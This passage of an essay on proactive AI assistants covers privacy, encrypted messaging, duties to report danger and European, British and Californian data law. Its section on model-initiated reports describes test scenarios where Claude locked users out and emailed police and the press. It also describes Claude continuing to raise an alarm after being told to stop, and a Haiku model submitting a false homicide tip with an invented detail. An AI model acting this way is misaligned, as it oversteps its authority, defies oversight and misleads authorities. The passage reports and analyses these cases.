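An assistant can often help without mentioning what it has inferred. When Gumbo's user model recorded that a participant enjoyed planning trips, Gumbo offered a few ideas for their honeymoon and left the planning to them, which the participant liked. *INLAY* (Suvarnapathaki, Kolavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft browser prototype that bases its suggestions on the page instead of the reader's history. It may, for example, place an offer to compare competing models beside a product's specifications.

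In 20-minute sessions, 12 people accepted 233 of its suggestions and dismissed 47, and they rated their sense of control at 4.7 out of 5. Novelty may explain some of these results, and the study had no comparison group. Several participants disliked suggestions that floated over the page and preferred those placed beside the relevant text. On familiar sites, some found the suggestions obvious, which may be a drawback of knowing so little about the reader.

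How a suggestion appears also matters. *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) describes a Google prototype for augmented-reality headsets that adapts its suggestions to the surroundings, choosing between an icon, a yes-or-no question and a list, and between sound and a visual display. Ten people rated their preference for it at 6.0 out of 7, against 3.8 for an assistant they had to address aloud. In the job case, an assistant would also have to consider who else can see the screen.

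The table gives four ways to offer help in the job case, and what a colleague who saw each one might conclude.

| What appears | What a colleague might conclude |
|---|---|
| "Since you're planning to leave, here are six posts" | She is leaving, even if she isn't |
| "Are you looking for a new job?" | The assistant has some reason to ask |
| "Save this advert?", beside an advert she has open | Nothing beyond what the open page shows |
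| A "save page" button that every user sees on every page | Nothing |

The question is more polite than the statement and lets her correct a mistake, but a colleague would learn almost as much from it. She is also expected to answer, and in a workspace her employer manages, a "yes" may be logged and a "no" may be a lie she has to keep up. The button is the safest of the four because it would be there whatever the assistant had inferred.

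On a laptop she shares with her family, the assistant could offer to save a job advert while she has it open, as long as the saved list requires her own login. In the employer's workspace, it shouldn't mention a job search unless she does, because the system may keep a copy even of a message that only she can see. She loses little, since she is already finding the adverts herself. When it shows her the manager's offer of the year-long project, it shouldn't add that the project would clash with her plans.

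If she saved an advert through her own account and it closes that night, her phone could show "A page you saved has a deadline today". She would know which page it meant without the message revealing it to a colleague who glanced at the phone.

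## What may an assistant do with what it learns about other people?

When a user connects her messages to an assistant, it can read what other people write to her. These people didn't choose the assistant, can't change its settings and often don't know about it. Most of what they write is ordinary, but occasionally something on the screen suggests that someone is in danger or has done something seriously wrong, and the assistant may be the first to notice.

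### An encrypted message gets another reader

Many people send private news through apps such as Signal and WhatsApp because these use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the company that carries the message can't read it. An assistant on the recipient's device reads the message after the app has unscrambled it. If the assistant's model runs in the cloud, the text then goes to the company that runs the model. In the illness case, the sister's diagnosis may end up on a company's server even if she sent it through an encrypted app. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* points out that a sender can't prevent this with her own privacy settings and has no way to know about it.

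Signal takes the strictest position of the messaging services. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, argues that an assistant with this kind of access makes the encryption irrelevant, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025) also quotes her calling the access "an attack vector", since an attacker could use the assistant to reach the messages.

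Signal can't do much about this alone. In May 2025 it began blacking out its window in Windows screenshots to keep messages out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly captures the screen. This uses a function meant for copy-protected films, and Signal warned that it could interfere with blind people's screen readers. It also works only while the recipient leaves it on. CircleID reports that Whittaker wants operating system makers to give app developers a setting that lets people opt in to or out of AI access.

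WhatsApp, whose owner Meta makes its own assistant, takes a milder position. In April 2025 it introduced a setting that lets people in a chat stop one another from using the messages for AI features. This is the closest thing yet to a way of marking messages as personal. But at launch the setting didn't block screenshots, so an assistant that reads the whole screen could still see the chat.

Companies that make assistants mostly answer that the user has agreed and that the company protects the text. Apple, for example, says the servers that handle larger requests keep nothing afterwards, and it lets outside researchers inspect the software. That is a good answer to the fear that Apple will read the sister's message, but it doesn't limit what the assistant does with the message for the user. Users also don't always make a deliberate choice to agree. In July 2025 Google gave its Gemini assistant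 access to WhatsApp on Android phones by default, and many users learned of it only from an email, according to CircleID.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), by researchers at New York University and Cornell, takes a position between Signal's and the assistant makers'. It holds that nobody can train a shared model on encrypted messages and still call the service end-to-end encrypted. Letting an assistant process the messages may be compatible with encryption, though the processing should preferably happen on the device. The paper also says that assistant features should generally be off by default, and it lists group consent among the issues designers must consider.

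Group consent is the difficult part. If every correspondent had a veto, the user would lose her assistant in any chat where one person refused. She has always been free to show a letter to her husband, and a blind user may need software to read it to her at all. The sister could reply that she can guess what the husband will see, and that he doesn't keep a searchable copy or work for a technology company. Both arguments are reasonable, and they fit different activities. The user's freedom to get help with her own mail covers software that reads a message and forgets it. It covers much less of what an assistant might do afterwards. (Some laws on intercepting messages also require consent from everyone in a conversation.)

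### Using, storing and replying

The sister wrote because she wanted the user to know about her illness, and perhaps to visit. She probably wouldn't object if the assistant looked up trains, since that helps the user respond as she hoped. A suggestion about the user's own health is less simple. If the illness runs in families, the user may need a test, and the diagnosis is then partly information about the user. The assistant may mention this, but preferably not in the same notification as the news of her sister's illness.

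Using what someone wrote can betray them even if it is never disclosed to anyone else. Suppose the two sisters own their late parents' house together and are negotiating over it. The assistant could point out to its user that her sister will probably need money soon and might take less for her half. This would help the user and disclose nothing, but the sister didn't send the news to weaken her own position. An assistant should therefore use a message only in ways that fit the sender's evident reason for writing it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly asks the model to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests.

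If an assistant stores a wrong inference about the sister, she can't read or correct it, whereas the user can do both with notes about herself if the assistant's maker lets her. Suppose a second test shows that the sister's diagnosis was wrong, and she tells the user by phone, where the assistant doesn't hear it. The note "sister is seriously ill" stays, and the assistant may go on to infer "sister can't work" and "sister may be depressed". A company whose assistant runs on the phones of five relatives could also combine what the sister told each of them, and learn more about her illness than any one of them knows.

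The assistant rarely needs such notes. "Visit sister on Friday" is enough to plan the journey, and the assistant can delete that note on Saturday. If it needs the diagnosis later, it can usually reread the message. A designer could reasonably let the assistant keep facts that the sister would expect the user to remember, such as her birthday or a nut allergy, for longer, but not let it store conclusions about her that she never stated.

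Acting towards the sister in the user's name is the most serious of the three. If the assistant answers, "I'm so sorry. I'll be there on Friday," the sister will believe that the user has read the news and is upset. She may write back about how frightened she is, confiding in a program while the user is asleep. The user can authorize the assistant to speak for her, but she can't consent to the deception on her sister's behalf.

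For the lunch invitation, a line saying that an assistant sent the reply would solve most of this. The same line wouldn't make a message of sympathy acceptable, because the sister wants the sympathy to come from the user. The assistant should quickly tell the user that her sister has written about something serious and let her answer. If the user can't be reached, and has agreed to such messages beforehand, the assistant could write, "This is her assistant. She's on a flight until six and hasn't seen your message yet." That is true, and the sister won't spend the afternoon wondering why nobody has replied.

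### What professionals owe to people in danger

A program that reads every message to help its user can also look for signs of crime. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that he came to the subject because AI was entering people's private messages and Europe was debating laws that would make services scan content.

Human professionals faced a similar question long before AI assistants did. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could easily have identified. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California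 Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, the therapist might warn the person, call the police or do something else.

One of the dissenting judges, William Clark, argued that therapists can't predict violence reliably and that patients would stop confiding in them, leaving dangerous people untreated. Some evidence supports his fear. A 2014 comparison of American states by the economist Griffin Edwards found about 5% more homicides where the law required therapists to warn. Other differences between the states might explain the result, but it does show that a duty to protect may not make people safer overall.

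California later limited its rule to serious threats against a victim whom the therapist can reasonably identify. Lawyers in most American states may break a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but usually don't have to. A Catholic priest may not reveal a confession for any reason. Most of the exceptions concern serious harm that somebody can still prevent, and a lawyer normally keeps a client's past crimes confidential. By that standard, if the sister mentions doing a little paid work while she claims sickness benefit, the assistant should not act on it.

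A therapist has advantages over an assistant because he has met the patient, can ask what she meant, and normally explains the limits of confidentiality before she says much.

### What developers tell the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of possible violence in ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems look for warning signs, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. The most serious cases receive a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

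OpenAI treats danger to the user herself differently. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that, under the policy OpenAI described in 2025, the company didn't automatically refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT points people towards crisis services instead. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may hear about signs of acute distress, but they get only the information they need to keep the child safe. Since July 2026 they also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). In April OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults, who would name a trusted contact in advance.

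The best-known failure to report came before these rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 after its systems detected possible misuse, but didn't tell the police. The following February, according to Canadian police, the 18-year-old account holder killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then promised to report credible threats even if the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. Its criteria are therefore broader than a Californian therapist's duty, which applies only when there is an identifiable victim. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI added that experts in mental health and behaviour now help it assess difficult cases.

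OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company hasn't said how many led to charges or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027. By comparison, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of the year. American law requires companies to make those reports. Software can recognise known images by comparing them with a list, but no such list exists for plans to commit murder.

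Referrals can turn out differently from case to case. The Korean news article *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. He planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports centre. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the local police. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

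In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son. They held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag, Rijo reports. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, OpenAI's report was seriously flawed, because a person may write something quite different than they otherwise would when a chatbot is playing along with a story.

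*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two similar referrals by Anthropic. On a Friday in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the San Francisco police the next Tuesday. He called the threat a joke, and the police hadn't arrested him by early September. Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she said she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a diary, and *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that she apparently didn't know staff could read what she wrote.

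Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet. Patients usually know roughly what would make a therapist break a confidence, but the woman with the diary had no comparable warning.

### One user in ten thousand

The argument for intervening is that people may die if nobody acts, and sometimes nobody else knows about the danger. A person who hides a plan from family and friends may still type it into a chatbot. If a company read the plan and kept quiet, then after a shooting it would struggle to justify its silence to the families. It remains uncertain whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the deaths in Tumbler Ridge, but it would have given somebody a chance to prevent them.

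The main difficulty is that few users are in danger or a danger to others. Suppose that one in 10,000 is, and that a detector flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table shows the result for a million users.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

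Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 (0.9%) are right. For half the alerts to be right, the detector could raise a false alarm for only about one in 11,000 people who are not in danger.

Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers confirm 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirm 1% of the false ones, they pass on 81 true cases and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the reports are right. But they have to read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who are in no danger. The calculation also assumes that reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the detector, though both may misread the same dark joke or chapter of a crime novel.

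In terms of expected value, whether 0.9% is enough to justify a report depends on how often reports prevent harm, and nobody has published a figure for that. Under Horvitz's rule, the threshold is loss / (loss + gain). Suppose saving a life is worth 1,000 times the harm of a false report. If every true report saved a life, the threshold would be 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the company should pass on every alert without review. If the police can prevent the harm in only one true case out of ten, the average gain falls to 100 times the loss, and the threshold rises to 1/101, or about 0.99%, which is slightly above 0.9%.

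Ten thousand false reports would also keep the police from other work. People who expect a police visit stop telling chatbots about their violent or suicidal thoughts, including people who might have calmed down or accepted a crisis line number. That leaves less for the detector to find, as Clark predicted for therapists. These harms are a strong reason not to report people on weak signs, though they don't rule out reporting a man who has chosen a car park and a date. OpenAI's decision to stop requiring a target and a time will probably bring more false alarms as well as more true ones.

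### Reports by the model itself

In all these referrals, people at the company decided to call the police. An assistant with access to email could contact the police on its own, but developers tell their models not to. OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from acting as enforcers of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, at least for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet and mistakes could do serious harm.

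The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the tests Anthropic ran before release, describes invented situations in which the model came across serious wrongdoing (Anthropic, 2025). When the model had tools such as email and instructions to act boldly or take initiative, it frequently locked users out of systems or wrote to the police and the press. In one scenario, it worked for a fictional drug company and emailed American regulators about plans to falsify a clinical trial. Anthropic thought such an intervention might be right in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

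In a more recent simulation, reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Claude flagged a failed safety test at Anthropic, its developer. A fictional version of the chief executive reviewed the evidence and told it to stop. Claude carried on raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. A model may therefore act on its own reading of the evidence even after the person in charge has rejected that reading. Researchers built these simulations to provoke a reaction, so they don't show how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

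The models in those tests had wrongdoing to report, though it was fictional. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), though the page contained no description of a suspect.

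The model found a form and filled it in plausibly, without trying to report a crime. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms. A list of forbidden actions will usually have gaps like this. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and didn't forward it, and the police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the incident in a category of sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, and says the cases Anthropic has found had minimal real-world impact.

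If a user's own assistant did this in her name, she would appear to be the witness and might have to convince detectives that she hadn't lied. The police would also have trouble checking an assistant's honest report. They can ask a human caller exactly what he saw and how he knows, but a model may add a detail it never observed, as Haiku did.

### Who should hear first?

An assistant can often alert someone without calling the authorities. Suppose the user's sister writes at two in the morning that she can't go on. The assistant should wake the user, if its settings allow that, and show her the message. It doesn't have to decide whether the sister is suicidal or just exhausted by treatment. The user knows her sister, can call her at once, and was the person her sister chose to tell. If it's a false alarm, the user loses some sleep, but no stranger has learned anything about her sister.

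When the user herself seems to be in danger, the assistant can ask her about it, offer a crisis line, and contact somebody she named while she was well. It shouldn't choose a relative to contact for her, because the person who lives with her and appears most often in her messages may be the one she fears. If an emergency leaves no time to ask, such as when she writes that she has taken an overdose, calling an ambulance is easier to defend than calling the police, because it brings treatment without accusing anyone.

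If the user is the one planning to hurt somebody, telling her what the assistant learned is useless, or worse. Sending the case to human reviewers, as the companies do, is better than letting the model act, provided that the threshold is public and the police get both sides of the conversation. A company that does this for its chatbot must also decide whether to do it for everything its assistant sees. The better default is to search only what the user tells the assistant. Someone who types a plan into ChatGPT is addressing the company's product, but her private notes and her friends' messages were never meant for it. Searching those too would catch some plans that the chat never reveals, but it would put everyone who writes to her under the same watch, with the same rate of false alarms.

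## What does data protection law already require?

A company whose assistant reads messages, whether to spot danger or to find its user a train, is processing personal data. In the European Union, the company must follow the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, and processing includes nearly anything a computer can do with the data, even deleting it.

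Inferences about a user can be personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam paper were the trainee's personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. An assistant's inference that its user wants to leave her employer is therefore personal data about her, even if she has no such plan.

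### Purposes

Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not further process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. It resembles Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, except that the use of data must fit the purposes the company announced rather than what people in that part of life expect.

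A purpose has to be fairly narrow. In 2013 Europe's data protection authorities said that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. "Helping you with your life" would probably be too vague as well, but "reading your order emails to find price drops" should be specific enough.

Article 6(4) of the GDPR applies when a company wants to use data for a new purpose and has neither consent nor a law that permits it. The company must consider five things: the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context of the collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. The context includes the relationship between the person and the company, so the person's expectations matter here too.

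This is only a test of compatibility and not a legal ground for processing, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*. The company also needs one of the six grounds in Article 6, such as consent, a contract with the person, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. (The GDPR's preamble suggests that a compatible use can rely on the original ground, and lawyers disagree about how far that goes.)

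### When ordinary data reveals something sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (case C-184/20), the Court held in 2022 that this also covers data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. Lithuania required heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but a partner's name usually shows whether someone is gay or straight. The Court therefore treated publishing it as processing special-category data.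 The law firm Van Bael & Bellis expected the ruling to have consequences far beyond such declarations (*CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*).

The Court went further in a 2023 case about Meta, holding that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data about the customer, even though the medicine may be for someone else.

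An assistant's maker therefore can't avoid Article 9 by showing that a guess about someone's health was wrong or tentative. But nobody has said how probable a conclusion must be before ordinary data "reveals" it. Gluten-free bread on a shopping list hints at coeliac disease, and if every such hint counted, Article 9 would cover almost all data.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if the person has explicitly consented, if it is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorises it. If the decision rests on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human review and contest the result.

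The leading case, C-634/21, concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not be making a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

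The judgment means that advice can legally be a decision if people routinely follow it. Suppose an employer buys software that scores its staff on how likely they are to resign, and managers rely heavily on the scores when choosing who will lead a long project. The company that produces the scores may then fall under Article 22, even though the managers make the choice.

Article 22 was written with banks and employers in mind, and it fits a user's own assistant less well. When the assistant suggests that she decline a project, she is both the person who follows the advice and the person it concerns. If it declines without asking her, software has made a decision that may well affect her significantly, but it has done so in her name. It is unclear whether a court would apply Article 22 to such an assistant.

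### Private use

The GDPR doesn't apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Its preamble gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. A user who has an assistant sort her family's messages is normally exempt, as she would be if she sorted them herself.

The Court reads the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer wrote on a public web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that this wasn't a purely personal activity, and that the information about the injury was health data. In *Ryneš* (2014), a man put a camera on his house after attacks on the house. He lost the exemption because the camera also filmed the street. By the same logic, a user who has her assistant publish information about her sister, or use that information for her job, can't safely rely on the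 exemption.

The company can't rely on the household exemption at all. According to its preamble, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for people's private activities. A controller decides why and how to process data, and a processor does it on a controller's instructions. If a provider uses the sister's message to improve its own models, it is a controller for that use, whatever it calls itself in its terms of service.

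If a model runs entirely on the user's laptop and nothing reaches its maker, the maker isn't processing the message and the user is exempt. The user's sister then has no claim under the GDPR against either of them, however many conclusions the laptop stores about her. This sensibly rewards keeping data away from large companies. But a local model can write to the user's manager as easily as a cloud model can, and once it does, the employer, which isn't exempt, holds health data about someone who doesn't work there.

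### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change several of these rules. It would narrow the definition of personal data and clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made it. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, which would have undone the Lithuanian judgment, but the Commission left that change out of the published proposal.

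The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council kept the existing definition of personal data and added safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI.

The most disputed part is a new Article 88bis on legitimate interests. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that it would make nearly any use of personal data lawful if it happens "in the context of AI", and that its safeguards only repeat duties companies already have. White describes the change as clarifying the lawful ground and the need for safeguards. If noyb is right, a company could read the sister's messages to run or improve an assistant without having to show that its interests outweigh hers. The company would still need an exception under Article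 9 to use her diagnosis, because a legitimate interest doesn't count as an exception.

None of this is law yet. A joint draft report from two European Parliament committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But Parliament must agree its position before it can negotiate with the Council. On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks in Parliament had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split.

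### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. Article 5 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* now makes explicit that purpose limitation also covers data a company obtained from someone other than the person it is about. The sister's message reaches the assistant this way.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A company may now let software make significant decisions about a person if the company tells her, lets her comment and contest the result, and provides a human to intervene. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

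The stricter rule still applies to decisions based even partly on special-category data. Such decisions need either explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest together with a contract or a legal basis. A company may therefore move from the lenient rule to the stricter one without intending to if its assistant infers an illness and relies on it for a significant decision.

A decision counts as solely automated under the Act if no human had a "meaningful" part in it. The definition doesn't require that human to work for the company, so a user's own approval might count. But if she taps "approve" without reading, her part would be hard to call meaningful, and most of the evidence on approval suggests that this is common.

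In January 2026 the ICO published its early thinking on AI agents. It isn't formal guidance, but of the regulators' documents covered here, it comes closest to describing a proactive assistant. The chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* says that the organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for the agent's errors. It warns organisations against defining their purposes for using data so broadly that they cover everything an agent might do, and against giving an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Many assistants ask for access to a whole inbox for roughly that reason.

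The ICO expects organisations to assess in advance whether an agent could infer special-category data while pursuing an innocent goal. If it could, they need an Article 9 condition and must tell people about the possibility, or they can try to stop the agent from drawing such inferences. The ICO thinks explicit consent will be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that works without the sensitive data.

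The chapter also describes how a false note in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions and can be passed to other agents or databases. The GDPR requires accurate data, but a mistake is difficult to correct when its source and copies are hard to find.

In March the ICO followed this with draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026). One example is an insurer that infers from social media posts whether someone drives safely, and sets their premium accordingly. The risk score is profiling, and basing the premium on it without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision. Using AI to summarise a meeting normally isn't one, because a summary rarely has significant effects.

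### California and inferences

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which covers larger businesses, lists inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to profile someone's preferences, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. If a company ran a user model such as GUM, the model's inferences would closely fit that description.

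In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general said that when people ask what a business knows about them, it must disclose the inferences it generated itself, including those drawn from public records. The business doesn't have to reveal how it made them if the method is a trade secret. The right to delete is narrower because it covers only information the business collected from the consumer. A Californian may therefore be able to see an inference such as "may want to leave her job" without having a clear right to make the business erase it.

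The Act also treats the contents of a person's mail, email and texts as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient. People may tell a business to use sensitive information only for what an average consumer would expect the service to need. This right applies only if the business is trying to infer something about them, so it would cover an assistant that reads texts to work out what their author wants, but usually not a spam filter. The Act protects residents, not only customers, so a user's sister in California could use this right without an account if she knew about the assistant.

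### Reading a message in transit

American interception laws are older and, in one respect, stricter. Federal law generally lets someone read or record a communication if one party agrees. California and about a dozen other states require everyone's agreement for at least some kinds of communication. California's 1967 law forbids reading a message in transit without every party's consent, and victims can claim $5,000 for each violation.

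Under the usual interpretation of the federal law, software intercepts a message only if it acquires the message in transit, and Californian courts have often read their state's law similarly. An assistant that opens the sister's text an hour after it arrived is therefore probably safe, while one that processes it on the way to the phone may not be, though the difference means little to the sister. Google once offered to settle a case about scanning Gmail for advertising by scanning emails only after delivery, but the judge rejected the settlement.

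Live conversations carry more risk because California separately forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. An assistant that takes notes from a meeting's audio should therefore have the agreement of everyone present. Deleting the recording afterwards doesn't replace their consent.

Courts also disagree about whether the maker of such software is an outsider. Some judges treat the software like a tape recorder that belongs to one of the speakers. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let callers sue over an AI system that listened to their customer-service calls, because Google was capable of using the calls to improve its models, whether or not it did. This reasoning is close to the rule proposed earlier for deciding whether a company is a recipient.

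### A right to reasonable inferences

None of these laws requires a company to show that its conclusions about people are well founded. Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that this is a gap in European law.

Wachter and Mittelstadt rely partly on rulings by the Court of Justice. In *YS* (2014), asylum applicants asked to see the legal analysis in their files, and the Court held that the analysis wasn't personal data, although the facts in it were. In *Nowak*, the Court interpreted personal data more broadly, but said that a candidate can't use the right to correct data to change wrong exam answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that data protection law mostly governs what goes into an assessment and gives people little power to dispute the assessment itself.

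The proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage reputations, or are used in important decisions despite being hard to verify. Before drawing one, a company would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and method are accurate and reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge an unreasonable inference.

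If a company wanted its assistant to infer resignation plans from browsing, it would have to explain why job adverts are a fair basis when people also read them before a pay review. It would also have to say why it wants the conclusion, and "to suggest courses" would be a weaker answer than "to help with an application the user has started". It would need an accuracy figure for resignation plans in particular, not an overall average like GUM's.

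Courts have filled part of the gap since 2019. The Lithuanian and SCHUFA judgments brought more inferences under strict rules, and in 2025 the Court confirmed that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. But a company can give a clear explanation even when the inference behind the decision is poor.

A harder objection is that regulators would have to decide which conclusions companies may draw about people, which many Americans would regard as a restriction on speech. In 2011 the US Supreme Court treated the creation and sharing of information as speech when it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets and other interests.

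In practice, an assistant's developers can't justify every conclusion in advance, because a language model produces conclusions they never listed. They could justify some types of conclusion, such as those about travel plans, and block others, such as those about pregnancy. Checking accuracy can also require the company to learn more about its users. To measure how often an assistant is right about resignations, for example, the company has to find out who resigned.

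The proposal suits lenders and insurers better, because they make a few kinds of inference about many people and use them for important decisions. But its requirement to give reasons for each kind of inference would be worth borrowing for AI assistants.

### The job case

Suppose the user lives in the EU, uses a private account, and connected her browser so that the assistant could find pages she had lost. Using her browsing to infer that she wants to leave her employer is a new purpose. The link to finding pages is weak, the browsing is private, and she could lose a promotion if the inference were exposed. The provider could store the inference where only she can read it, but that probably isn't enough to make the new purpose compatible, so it should ask her. The provider wouldn't need to apply the compatibility test if it had told her clearly at the start that it would infer her goals to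 suggest help, and she had agreed.

Resignation plans aren't special category data. Her browsing might still fall under Article 9 if the job adverts she viewed were all for posts at one trade union that hires only members, or if she had searched for jobs that suit people with her illness.

Suppose an assistant notes that an employee has been looking at job adverts in a workspace her employer manages. The employer is normally a controller, and the exemption for private life doesn't apply. Her consent would count for little, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employers. The employer might claim a legitimate interest in knowing who will leave, but that interest would have to outweigh hers in looking at adverts without being watched. An access request might show her the note, but only if she suspects it exists.

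### The illness case

The diagnosis is health data about the sister, and only she can give explicit consent to its use. She hasn't made it public, and the exception for emergencies covers people who can't consent. A provider acting as a controller therefore has no obvious exception to rely on.

A literal reading would also make webmail unlawful whenever somebody mentions an operation, and regulators haven't generally treated it that way. A provider has the best defence if it only carries out the user's private instructions, keeps nothing for its own purposes and draws no further conclusions about the sister. The comparison with webmail fails once the provider stores "sister is seriously ill" in a profile and uses that to predict what the user will buy.

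Controllers must also tell people when they obtain data about them from someone else, normally within a month. They are exempt if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a provider holding data about the correspondents of millions of users would claim that exemption. People can't exercise their rights over processing they don't know about, which the ICO calls "invisible processing".

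Looking up trains adds little to the provider's legal problems, but telling the manager adds a good deal, because it passes on a diagnosis for a purpose unrelated to the sister's reason for writing. The employer would then need its own justification for keeping the diagnosis.

### From suggestion to action

Most of these duties begin when the company's software reads the message, so they apply even if the assistant never shows the user anything. The table compares a suggestion and an action by a provider's cloud assistant under European rules.

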